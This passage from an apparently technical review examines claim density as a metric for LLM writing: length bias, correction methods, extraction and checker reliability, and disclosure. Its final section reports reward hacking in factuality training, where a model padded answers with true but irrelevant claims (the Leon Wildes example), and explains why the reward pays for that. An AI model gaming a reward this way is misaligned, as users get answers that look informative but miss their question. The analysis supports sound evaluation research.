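| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen-Plus | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 22.11 | 10.32 | 10.49 | 11.32 |
| Retrieval with an outline | 19.70 | 11.31 | 10.51 | 10.44 |
| STORM | 19.33 | 10.28 | 10.82 | 11.57 |
| Co-STORM | 19.53 | 11.52 | 10.33 | 11.66 |
| OmniThink | 22.31 | 11.66 | 10.87 | 11.72 |

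With GPT-4o, OmniThink's lead over plain retrieval is 0.20, or less than 1%. The paper reports how much the judge's ratings varied over three runs, but not how much Knowledge Density did. OmniThink came first with all four models, which suggests the lead isn't pure chance, but few readers would notice a difference of one claim in a hundred. The lead over STORM is 15% with GPT-4o but only 0.5% with o1-preview.

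The choice of model affected scores far more than the method did. GPT-4o's articles scored almost twice as high as those of the other three models. GPT-4o may write more densely, but it also extracted the claims, so it may just extract more of them from its own prose.

The paper and its appendices give no unit for $L$. A value of 22 claims per 100 words would be plausible, because the biographies that Min and colleagues annotated contain about 25 facts per 100 words. A value of 22 claims per 100 tokens, or roughly 30 per 100 words of English, would also be plausible. Without the unit, the scores can be compared with each other but not with densities from other studies. *Enhancing LLMs via High-Knowledge Data Selection* (2025) also defines a "knowledge density", but it gives the unit as knowledge elements per token.

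### Whether readers prefer dense text

Xi and colleagues also tested whether readers value density. They collected 50 separate facts and had GPT-4o write a 500-word article from them, then reduced the number of facts while keeping the length the same. Three volunteers and three language models gave the articles preference scores.

| Facts supplied | Facts per 100 words | Volunteers | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
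|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The volunteers' scores add up to 10, as they would if each volunteer had ranked four articles from 1 to 4 and the researchers had averaged the ranks. In that case, a score of 3.8 means that the article with 50 facts usually came first. Ranks don't show how strong a preference is, so the scores don't mean that the volunteers liked this article almost four times as much as the one with 20 facts.

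With three volunteers, the test can show only that these readers preferred more facts when the length stayed the same. It can't show how widely other readers share that preference, or whether the preference would continue beyond 50 facts. It also doesn't test the metric, because the researchers knew how many facts they had supplied and didn't need to extract or deduplicate claims.

An earlier experiment did find a point at which readers began to prefer less density. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarize 100 news articles and then rewrite each summary four times. Each rewrite had to add one to three missing *entities*, such as people, places or organisations, without making the summary longer or dropping anything already in it. They call this method Chain of Density.

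Four of the paper's authors read all five versions of each summary, in random order, and chose the best. GPT-4 also rated the summaries from 1 to 5.

| Version | Tokens | Entities | Entities per 100 tokens | First-place votes | Informativeness (GPT-4) | Coherence (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 8.3% | 4.34 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 67 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 30.8% | 4.62 | 4.92 |
| 3 | 67 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 23.0% | 4.67 | 4.84 |
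| 4 | 69 | 10.8 | 15.8 | 22.5% | 4.74 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 72 | 12.1 | 16.7 | 15.5% | 4.73 | 4.61 |

The densest version received half as many votes as the second version. GPT-4 rated each rewrite less coherent than the version before it, and its informativeness ratings stopped rising after the fourth version.

Adams and colleagues put the preferred density at about 15 entities per 100 tokens, because the median vote went to the third version. Human-written summaries of the same articles have a density of 15.1, while GPT-4's summaries from an ordinary prompt have 12.2. But the second version, with 12.9, received the most votes, so the evidence for 15 over 13 is weak. The voters also agreed on individual summaries only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.112 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The first version is also a poor baseline, because the prompt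 told GPT-4 to fill it with vague phrases such as "this article discusses".

When GPT-4 summarised a story about a cyberattack on the French television network TV5Monde, it compressed the attack into an awkward sentence to make room for the number of homes the network reaches and the name of a partner organisation. The voters preferred the less dense version. For a football story, they preferred the denser version, which added the opposing team and its goalscorers. The extra details helped when they were part of the story and the sentence remained easy to read.

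The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Entities per token can't be compared directly with facts per word, and the articles with 50 facts may still have been below the density at which readers lose patience.

Both experiments kept the length constant, so the denser text always contained more information. They therefore can't show whether readers would choose a short, dense note over a longer report with more facts, which is the comparison where dividing by length matters most.

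### Why a ratio favours very short texts

Suppose a text has $c$ claims in $w$ words, and the writer adds a passage with $a$ new claims in $b$ words. Density rises if

$$\frac{c+a}{w+b} > \frac{c}{w}$$

Multiplying out gives $wc + wa > wc + cb$, and removing $wc$ from both sides leaves $wa > cb$, or

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{c}{w}$$

A passage therefore raises a text's density only if it is denser than the text so far. If no claims repeat, a text's density is the average density of its sentences, weighted by length. Repeated claims can only lower the text's density below this average, so no text can be denser than its densest sentence.

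For example, "The trial enrolled 412 patients and cut their average blood pressure slightly" has two claims in 12 words, or 16.7 per 100 words. The 1,000-word example report has 40 claims, or 4.0 per 100 words. The sentence scores more than four times as high as the report, even if it comes from that report.

A writer can therefore keep raising the density by deleting text. The table starts from one possible breakdown of the example report: 24 claims in 300 words of findings, 12 in 250 words of definitions and background, 4 in 300 words of reasoning, and none in 150 words of transitions.

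| What the writer deletes next | Claims left | Words left | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Transitions | 40 | 850 | 4.7 |
| Reasoning | 36 | 550 | 6.5 |
| Definitions and background | 24 | 300 | 8.0 |
| Everything but the densest sentence | 2 | 12 | 16.7 |

The definitions and background have a density of 4.8, which is above the initial average, so deleting them first would lower the score. Deleting the transitions and reasoning raises the average to 6.5, and deleting the definitions and background would then raise it further.

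Reasoning scores especially low because deduplication also counts against it. A sentence that repeats two earlier findings and draws a conclusion from them contains three claims, but only the conclusion is new. If the sentence has 30 words, its density is 3.3 claims per 100 words, below the report's average. The report would score higher if it listed the two findings and left the reader to draw the conclusion. A transition usually contains no claims, although it can show the reader how two paragraphs relate.

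This bias appeared in a 2026 experiment on retrieving health information. The first formula divided verified claims by tokens, and its scores had a correlation of −0.86 with document length, so shorter documents tended to score higher. Short documents can be denser, as an abstract usually is compared with the full paper, but dividing by length can also create such a correlation. If every document had ten claims, density would fall as length rose.

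The densest texts in an existing collection aren't always short. *Enhancing LLMs via High-Knowledge Data Selection* selected the million densest samples from the Pile, a large training corpus, and they averaged 20,950 tokens. The million samples with the highest *coverage*, the share of all known knowledge elements that appear in a text, averaged 811 tokens. These figures are puzzling because adding text can never lower coverage, and the paper may have them swapped. If they are correct, one possible reason is that the paper's density metric counts repeated elements, so a long list of the same terms can score well.

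### Correcting for length

Several methods prevent a single sentence from scoring higher than a report. The table shows how four of them score the same five texts. The last text is a longer report that adds 30 useful claims in another 1,000 words. Each column has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Text | Claims | Words | Plain density | At least 30 claims | 500 words added to length | 2 claims charged per 100 words | Target of 1,000 words |
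|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densest sentence | 2 | 12 | 16.7 | 0 | 0.39 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Short note | 4 | 100 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Example report | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.67 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| Padded report | 40 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Longer report | 70 | 2,000 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.80 | 30.0 | 1.8 |

A minimum claim count gives a score of zero to any text with too few claims. This excludes the sentence and the note, but density alone still determines the score of any text that reaches the minimum. With a minimum of 30, fifteen sentences as dense as that one would have 30 claims in 180 words and score 16.7, so the writer still has a reason to delete definitions and reasoning. A report with 29 claims would score zero. A smoother version multiplies density by the fraction of the minimum that the text reaches, much as F1@K gives partial credit below its target.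 The sentence would then score 16.7 × 2/30 = 1.1. Both versions require the evaluator to know roughly how many claims a good answer needs.

Adding a constant $m$ to the length changes the score to

$$\frac{100\,c}{w+m}$$

The constant can represent the effort of opening and starting to read a document, however short it is. With $m = 40$, the sentence and the example report tie, and any larger value gives the report the higher score. A passage now raises the score if it has more than $c/(w+m)$ claims per word. For the example report with $m = 500$, that threshold is 2.67 claims per 100 words, so a background passage with 3 per 100 words raises the score instead of lowering it.

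The longer report scores higher than the example report only if the constant $m$ is above about 333. The constant has little effect on long texts. For example, adding 500 to a length of 10,000 words lowers the score by about 5%.

A fixed price per word replaces the ratio with a subtraction. If each word costs $\lambda$ claims, the score is

$$c - \lambda w$$

With $\lambda = 0.02$, a passage raises the score if it has more than 2 claims per 100 words, no matter how dense the rest of the text is. Deleting transitions therefore doesn't make the definitions look worse, although it does under plain density. Length penalties in training can work similarly.

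If the length penalty is too high, the bias towards very short texts returns. At 5 claims per 100 words, the example report would score −10 and the single sentence 1.4. If the penalty is too low, a writer can keep raising the score by adding easy facts. At 2 claims per 100 words, each additional 100 words with 3 new claims adds a point, and the score has no upper limit. Capping the number of claims that earn credit would limit this, but the cap is another number to choose.

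A metric with a target length penalizes texts that are too short or too long. The last column of the table multiplies density by the ratio between the text's length and the target, with the shorter of the two divided by the longer. If the text is below the target, the result is the number of claims per 100 words of *target* length, so writing less doesn't raise the score and adding a transition doesn't lower it. But the longer report scores less than half as much as the example report, even though it contains 30 more useful claims. That makes sense if the user asked for about 1,000 words, but not if the evaluator chose the target arbitrarily.

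A simpler way is to give every system the same word limit, as Adams and colleagues did for their summaries. If all the texts are about the same length, density and claim count rank them in the same order, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for length.

The health retrieval system grouped documents of similar length and scored each document by how many standard deviations its density was above or below its group's average. Suppose reports of about 1,000 words have an average density of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and single sentences average 10 with a standard deviation of 4. The example report would score (4.0 − 3.0)/0.5 = 2.0, and the densest sentence would score (16.7 − 10)/4 = 1.7. This method is fairer to long documents than plain density, but it does not reward a document for containing more information, so a very dense sentence could still beat a good report. That may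 be acceptable for retrieval, where the aim is to find dense passages that a model can use.

The developers concluded that their new score was independent of length because the remaining correlation had a p-value of 0.075, just above the usual limit of 0.05. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the p-value they gave for the original correlation implies a sample of only about 22 documents. If the second test used the same documents, the remaining correlation would be about 0.39 in size, which is smaller than the original 0.86 but still substantial.

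Finally, an evaluator can report the claim count and density separately. Together they rank the example report above both the short note and the padded report. They can't rank it against the longer report, which has more claims but a lower density, because that depends on how much the reader wants to know and how long they are willing to read.

Claypoole and colleagues propose a related analysis for summaries, based on *rate-distortion theory*, the study of how much information a shorter description loses. Comparing the loss at several lengths would show more than a single ratio. Separate figures work well for comparing finished reports, but a training reward has to combine them into one number.

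### Density in a handover study

A study of handover reports shows how density can be useful alongside other measures. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026), 13 students played a game loosely based on a hospital ward. They had ten minutes to bring medicines and messages to five patients in different rooms, then five minutes to write a report for someone who would take over. An LLM wrote further reports from the players' reports and the game's log. One version covered everything known about the game, while another covered only what the next player still had to do.

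Bishop and colleagues measured how much searching a report would save the next player. If a patient could be in any of five rooms, naming the right room saves the whole cost of the search, and narrowing it down to two rooms saves 1 − 2/5, or 60% of it. They call the total saving per token *task-value density*:

$$\text{task-value density} = \frac{\text{search cost saved}}{\text{tokens}}$$

Claim density would count the location of a patient who still needs medicine the same as a detail about a finished task. Task-value density weights each piece of information by how much effort it saves.

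They warn that the ratio alone "can reward degenerately short outputs", so they interpret it only alongside the total saving, the cost of false information and the length of the reports. Under their scoring rules, a report that doesn't mention a need that has already been met gets full credit for it, because the next player has nothing left to find out. In such a game, even a one-word report would save some search cost, and dividing that saving by one token would give a very high density.

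The shorter, task-focused reports saved more search cost per token than the exhaustive ones, and the other measures make it less likely that they did so by leaving out what mattered. The combined cost, which adds the remaining search cost to three times the cost of false information, was almost equal, with a median of 370 units for the task-focused reports and 361 for the exhaustive ones (lower is better). But its makeup differed, which the density alone doesn't show. False information accounted for a median of 37% of the cost in the task-focused reports and 55% in the exhaustive ones, and omissions accounted for the rest.

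These figures are estimates from a model of the game, because nobody continued the game using the reports. The researchers also chose the factor of three, and they use the combined cost only as a description.

Besides the current state of the game, the players' own notes often included strategy, such as warnings, priorities and routes that had already failed. This advice could help the next player, but task-value density counts it only as added length, so deleting it would have raised the reports' density.

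## How reliable the counts are

Scoring the same report twice can give different densities, even with the same instructions. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation and the effect of several settings on one set of responses.

The study compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five versions of it trained to be more factual. The models answered 495 requests for biographies and 253 general instructions that call for facts. VeriScore scored the answers by checking each claim against ten web search results. One trained version gave answers of only a few words, so the ranges below cover the other five models, including the original. The study mostly reports claim counts, precision and F1@K rather than density.

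### Scoring the same text twice

Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. This is a strict test, because a single changed word makes two lists different. For example, *VeriFastScore* compared its claims and verdicts with VeriScore's and found that 23.7% matched exactly, but 71.6% matched when paraphrases were accepted.

The overlap between repeated lists of claims is more informative than whether their counts match. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracted claims three times from the same reasoning text and divided the number of claims that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.89 for text by one model and 0.79 for text by another. Two lists of 25 claims with 22 in common have an overlap of 22/28, or 0.79, so lists can differ noticeably even when their counts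 are the same.

The noise affects the final score. Amatya and colleagues used SAFE to score one model twice on 64 prompts, and its F1@100 differed by 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 5.0. They had earlier scored a trained model and its base model in separate sessions and measured a gain of 2.7 points, which this noise could explain. When they scored both models in one session on the same 190 prompts, the gain was again 2.7 points, but the interval was 1.3 to 4.2, so the gain was probably real.

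Averages over many texts are steadier than scores for single texts. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on questions whose answers are lists, a judge scored the same answers five times. Between 86 and 90% of the answers got the same score every time, and the average over 9,045 answers changed by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Having the model write new answers adds variation that rescoring the same answers would miss. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) put the same medical questions to several models three times. GPT-4.1-mini's answers contained 570, 567 and 539 claims in total, a range of about 6%.

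### Changing the settings

Switching extractors can change the count far more than rerunning the same one. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, VeriScore extracted 7,475 claims from a collection of texts, while another extractor, DnD, extracted 29,036. Part of the gap comes from differences in what counts as a claim, since VeriScore found claims in 40% of the sentences and DnD in 97%. DnD also extracted more claims from the sentences where it found any, averaging 4.6 per sentence compared with VeriScore's 2.9.

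The counts also depend on the evidence used to check the claims. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims with the same model, but against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points. For the untrained model, it fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and the average number of supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5, which would cut that model's density by more than half. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

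The new evidence also changed the ranking of the models. Two of the trained models, FLAME and FactGRPO, had slightly lower precision than the untrained model when claims were checked against web evidence but higher precision when they were checked against Wikipedia, and for FactGRPO the difference was statistically significant. A true claim without retrieved support gets the same label as a false one, so a model's precision can fall because it writes about things that the source omits.

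Adding a relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions. It also reduced the number of supported claims by 8 to 12% on biographies and 19 to 25% on general instructions. Because the responses stayed the same length, the density of supported claims would fall by the same percentages.

The target $K$ had a similar effect on F1@K. The same biographies from the untrained model scored 0.44 with $K = 5$ and 0.33 with $K = 29$. Each $K$ was a median taken over a different group of models. Adding just one model to the group raised $K$ from 20 to 23 for biographies and from 19 to 21 for general instructions, and the only statistically significant F1@K gain among the models with long answers disappeared. Claim density avoids this problem because it doesn't use $K$.

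Changing the judge model can also shift a count without changing its accuracy much. *RadMatch* (2026) counts errors in radiology reports. Its agreement with radiologists was almost the same with three different judge models, but the judges found an average of 1.41, 1.46 and 1.62 errors per report. The highest count is 15% above the lowest, so comparing counts from different judges could show a difference that isn't in the reports.

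### Repeated claims

VeriScore doesn't remove repeated claims. In an example from the appendix of Amatya and colleagues' paper, it extracted "Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader" and then the same sentence with "an" in place of "a", and counted both as supported. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, so it doesn't show how much repetition inflates the counts.

In a medical study, Jung and colleagues used a program to remove redundant claims from each sentence's list, then asked doctors to review 200 sentences. The doctors found no redundancy in the lists for 90.5% of the sentences. This check didn't cover claims repeated across sentences, which are more common in a long report.

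### The human audit

Two of the paper's authors separately labelled the same 300 claims from Amatya and colleagues' benchmark without seeing the program's labels. They judged whether the evidence supported each claim and whether the claim was relevant to the prompt. Both decided that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Elsewhere, the paper gives the example of song titles that VeriScore extracted as claims and marked as supported.

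VeriScore's support labels matched those of the two people on 84% of the claims they had labeled the same way. The relevance filter matched their labels on 86%. The two people agreed with each other on 78% of support labels and 84% of relevance labels. The errors were very uneven, although the overall rates look good by comparison. The counts in this table are approximations based on the percentages in the paper.

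| Program's label | Claims on which both people agreed | Share where they confirmed the label |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 122 | 97% |
| Not supported | 81 | 65% |
| Relevant | 159 | 99% |
| Irrelevant | 65 | 55% |

The program was almost always right when it kept a claim, but it was right only 55% of the time when it removed one for irrelevance. That figure is based on about 65 removed claims, so its margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points.

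The sample contained equal numbers of claims with each combination of labels, so 84% and 86% are not the agreement rates for a typical response. The table also leaves out claims on which the two annotators disagreed, which were probably harder to judge. The annotators judged support only from the evidence they were shown, so the audit doesn't count true claims for which the search found nothing. These would lower the count further.

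### What the uneven errors do to density

Together, the two kinds of error make density too low, because the relevance filter wrongly removes far more claims than it wrongly keeps. In the 1,000-word example report, the filter kept 40 of 48 claims and removed 8. If the audit's rates applied, 99% of the kept claims and 45% of the removed claims would be relevant, a total of 43.2. The density would be 4.3 claims per 100 words instead of 4.0.

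This error varies between reports because it depends on how many claims the filter removes. Suppose a second report of the same length also has 48 unique, supported claims but more background, and the filter removes 16 claims.

| | Example report | Report with more background |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the filter kept | 40 | 32 |
| Claims the filter removed | 8 | 16 |
| Reported density | 4.0 | 3.2 |
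| Relevant claims at the audit's rates | 43.2 | 38.9 |
| Density at the audit's rates | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The filter's mistakes account for almost half of the reported gap of 0.8. Without them, the gap is about 0.4. Most of the loss was in the report that explained more.

Checkers can overcount supported claims as well as undercount them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers checked claims from AI-written research reports against the cited sources. The researchers and an LLM judge agreed on whether the sources fully supported a claim 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the LLM accepted a claim that the researchers rejected, so density calculated from the LLM's judgments would be too high.

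### Correcting for a known error rate

If people label a sample of the claims, an evaluator can estimate the checker's error rates and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing. Let $q_1$ be the share of truly supported claims that the checker accepts, $q_0$ the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, and $p$ the share of all claims that it accepts. The true share of supported claims is then

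$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

In one of their examples, $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.7. With these rates, the count for the example report needs no correction. If 60 of its 80 claims are supported, the checker wrongly rejects 6 of those and wrongly accepts 6 of the other 20, so it still counts 60. But if it accepts 40 of 80 claims in another report, the true share is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.33, or about 27 claims. The checker's counts therefore understate the gap between the two reports, giving 20 claims instead of about 33.

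The correction requires many human labels. In an example where the judge accepts 30% of the answers, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labelled cases for a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Jung and colleagues' experts took six minutes per claim on average, so 200 claims would take one expert 20 hours. The labels also contain errors. In the pilot study for *DeepFact*, experts with PhD-level knowledge were slower and made more mistakes when a report fell just outside their specialty, even within research on language models.

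Reusing a judge's error rates for different models is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but two judges scored it 11.5 and 12.7 points lower because they were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened these gaps to 21.8 and 33.0 points.

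Density scores could be biased against some writing styles. If a checker often rejects long claims with several conditions, it will undercount a careful writer's claims more than those of a writer who uses short, simple sentences. The evaluator therefore needs labelled claims from each system in the comparison to check for this bias.

### How the errors combine

With $N$ extracted claims and $w$ words, density is a product:

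$$\text{claim density} = \frac{100}{w} \times N \times s \times u \times r$$

Here $s$ is the share of claims that pass the support check, $u$ is the share of supported claims left after deduplication, and $r$ is the share of those that pass the relevance filter. For the example report, the density is (100/1,000) × 80 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.83 = 4.0. A 10% error in any factor changes the density by 10%, and errors in different factors can add up or cancel out.

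The next table applies the audit's rates to both the support check and the relevance filter. The last column also assumes that deduplication found only 12 of the 16 repeats among the 60 accepted claims. That assumption is invented, because the audit didn't test deduplication.

| | Reported | Support and relevance corrected | Repeats corrected as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 60 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
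| Unique claims | 48 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| Relevant claims | 40 | 46.9 | 43.0 |
| Density per 100 words | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

Correcting the first two errors raises the density by 17%, and correcting the third removes more than half of that increase. The reported density can be close to the true value because these errors happen to offset each other. They would offset each other to a different degree in a report with fewer repeats or more background.

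Extraction faults can have little effect on precision. For *VetScore* (2026), a metric for veterinary answers, reviewers checked how a program split 120 passages into claims and found faults, mostly minor, in 11. Correcting them changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, but changed the average over all 120 passages by only 0.006. The effect on density might be larger, because three of the faults left a passage insufficiently split, which directly lowers the claim count.

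### How large a difference has to be

*RubricAtlas* (2026), which scores research reports against checklists, measured how much its scores change in a repeat run with slightly different instructions. The standard deviation was 4.1 points for a single report and 0.42 for an average over 98 tasks. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the difference between two single reports would need to be about 11 points, and the difference between two averages about 1.2.

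A second judge in the same study scored reports 8 points lower on average but ranked the systems in mostly the same order. It reversed one of the 36 pairs of systems that the first judge had scored more than one point apart, and none of the 28 pairs more than two points apart.

None of these studies measured the run-to-run noise of a density score, so the following calculation uses invented errors. Suppose that random errors have standard deviations of 6% for extraction, 5% each for support and deduplication, and 4% for relevance. If they are independent, their squares add up:

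$$\sqrt{6^2 + 5^2 + 5^2 + 4^2} \approx 10\%$$

The difference between two reports has an error about 1.4 times that of a single report, and must exceed about twice that error, or 28%, to be significant at the 95% level. A report with a density of 4.0 would be hard to distinguish from one with 5.0. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces this threshold to about 3%, but the gap between two systems also varies from prompt to prompt, so the real threshold would be higher. Jung and colleagues calculated that they needed 268 questions to reliably detect a difference of 0.037 in F1.

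Small gaps between systems are weak evidence even in large tests. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, found that the uncertainty from running its judge repeatedly was about as large as the gap between adjacent models in the ranking. It recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

Adding prompts doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. For example, the relevance filter's mistakes would put the report with more background at a disadvantage in every run. A practical test is to recompute the densities with another extractor, another evidence source and no relevance filter. If the systems' order changes, the evaluator shouldn't claim that one writes more densely, even if the confidence interval is narrow.

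### What to disclose with a density score

The most useful thing to report is the number of claims left after each step. A reader who sees "80 extracted, 60 supported, 48 unique and 40 relevant claims in 1,000 words" can compute precision, redundancy and density, and see the effect of each filter, none of which is possible from "4.0" alone.

The numerator also needs a definition. Amatya and colleagues report that the "claim density" of one retrained model rose from 7.7 to 10.0 per 100 words, but unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. Their figure seems to include both, so it can't be compared with a density that counts only supported claims.

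Empty responses need a stated rule. In the same study, the model with very short answers had a precision of 0.10 on general instructions when responses without claims scored zero, and 0.78 when the researchers left those responses out. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing claim counts and abstention rates alongside scores that account for relevance. Fiedler's checklist adds the judge's error rates and an explanation of what each confidence interval covers. For claim density, a full disclosure would include:

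| Item | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Length | The unit, and whether headings, tables and references count |
| Extraction | The model version, the full prompt with its examples, and the average number of claims per sentence |
| Evidence | The source, the search date, and the treatment of claims with no evidence |
| Repeats | The matching rule and threshold, and the treatment of summaries |
| Relevance | The instructions, the intended reader, and the density without the filter |
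| Human audit | The sample design, and separate error rates for kept and removed claims in each system |
| Noise | The results of repeated scoring, and whether the systems answered the same prompts |

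## What happened when claim counts were used as rewards

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how claim counts work as a reward, because it reports several training runs of the same model with different parts of the reward switched on.

Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, make more factual errors than similar models that answer directly. Across six benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1's average precision was 10 points lower than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points lower than Qwen 2.5 32B's. They suspected that the reasoning models' training had focused mainly on mathematics and code, so they designed a reward for factual questions.

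### A reward with three parts

The reward uses VeriScore to count the extracted claims $T$ and the supported claims $S$ in an answer:

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer}]$$

The first part is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards the detail level, and the logarithm makes each additional claim worth less than the one before. The third is a fixed bonus for an answer that a judge model prefers to the untrained model's answer, and is meant to keep answers relevant. An answer in the wrong format scores −1 regardless of its content.

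Suppose an answer has 40 claims, the evidence supports 30 of them, and the judge prefers the answer. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the three parts of the reward are 0.73, 0.03 and 0.10, so precision makes up most of it.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained in two stages. In the first, it wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 synthetic questions and then learned to imitate the most precise one. The second stage used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on about 4,000 further questions. The model wrote four answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the four more likely.

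VeriScore's original software takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for computing rewards during training. Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and reduced the time to less than five seconds.

### What each part changed

They evaluated the trained models with the original VeriScore and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the untrained model's answer to the same question. A win rate above 50% means GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer more often than not. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

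| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
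| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that a model can raise its precision by writing less, but their precision-only run raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. One likely reason is that the reward adds 1 to the denominator, so an answer with a single true claim scores only 1/2.

The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and 63% more supported claims than the untrained model, but it also has the lowest win rate. The researchers found general statements in its answers that were true but had little to do with the question. An evaluator using only claim counts would have chosen this model over the one with the 54.4% win rate.

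The detail term can explain little of this change. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds about 0.002 to the reward when $\lambda = 0.01$, while the rise in precision adds about 0.05. Easy true statements raise both precision and the number of supported claims, so most of the reward gain could come from the precision term. The paper gives one result per setting, so part of the difference may also be chance variation between training runs.

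Adding the relevance bonus to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer, but raised the win rate by 10.9 points. Chen and colleagues chose this version, whose reward has no separate term for the number of claims, as their main model.

The last row of the table shows that the bonus stops working if the detail term has too much weight. With $\lambda = 0.1$, going from 29.0 to 44.2 supported claims adds about 0.04 to the reward. The win rate fell by 8.7 points, which lowers the reward by only about 0.009 at a bonus of 0.1 per win. (This calculation uses GPT-4o's win rate, and the training judge's may differ.) A model can therefore give less relevant answers and still earn a higher reward.

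In an extreme case from an early experiment, the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered information on immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and a high detail level, but told the user only one thing about Wildes.

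Chen and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't generate new answers during training. They paired answers to the same question whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, and trained the model to prefer the more precise one. The length limit kept the model from learning to write less, but it didn't keep the answers useful. The model reached a precision of 67.8% with 25.7 supported claims, and its win rate was 37.8%.

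### How far to trust the win rate

The evidence of a problem comes from the win rate, which doesn't measure accuracy. QwQ-32B had a win rate of 68.0% against Qwen 2.5 32B, even though its precision was 13 points lower. LLM judges can also favor longer answers, but that bias would make the low win rates more convincing, because GPT-4o rejected answers that contained more supported claims.

The main model's win rate also varied by benchmark. It was 65.2% on LongFact, a set of questions about specific objects and concepts, and 59.8% on biographies, but 47.1% on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-verified questions. On two other benchmarks, it was within 1.3 points of 50%.

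No humans checked the answers, because of the cost. Using different models for training and evaluation gives some protection against a model that learns the quirks of one judge, but less against weaknesses in VeriScore itself, such as counting repeated claims, since both versions share them.

The experiment also can't show whether claim density rose. The main model wrote 23% more supported claims than the untrained model, but its answers also became longer early in training, and Chen and colleagues don't report average lengths for the models in the table.

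### Why true but irrelevant claims pay

Amatya and colleagues examined why this reward still favours more claims when $\lambda$ is 0. If $P = S/T$ is the precision, the first part of the reward is

$$\frac{S}{T+1} = P \cdot \frac{T}{T+1}$$

The fraction $T/(T+1)$ approaches 1 as $T$ grows, so it lowers the scores of very short answers substantially and those of long answers very little. With a precision of 0.80, an answer with 5 claims scores 0.67, one with 20 scores 0.76, and one with 50 scores 0.78.

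A stronger incentive comes from claims that are safer than the rest of the answer. If the model adds one claim that the evidence will support with probability $q$, the expected score rises if

$$\frac{S+q}{T+2} > \frac{S}{T+1}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q > \frac{S}{T+1}$$

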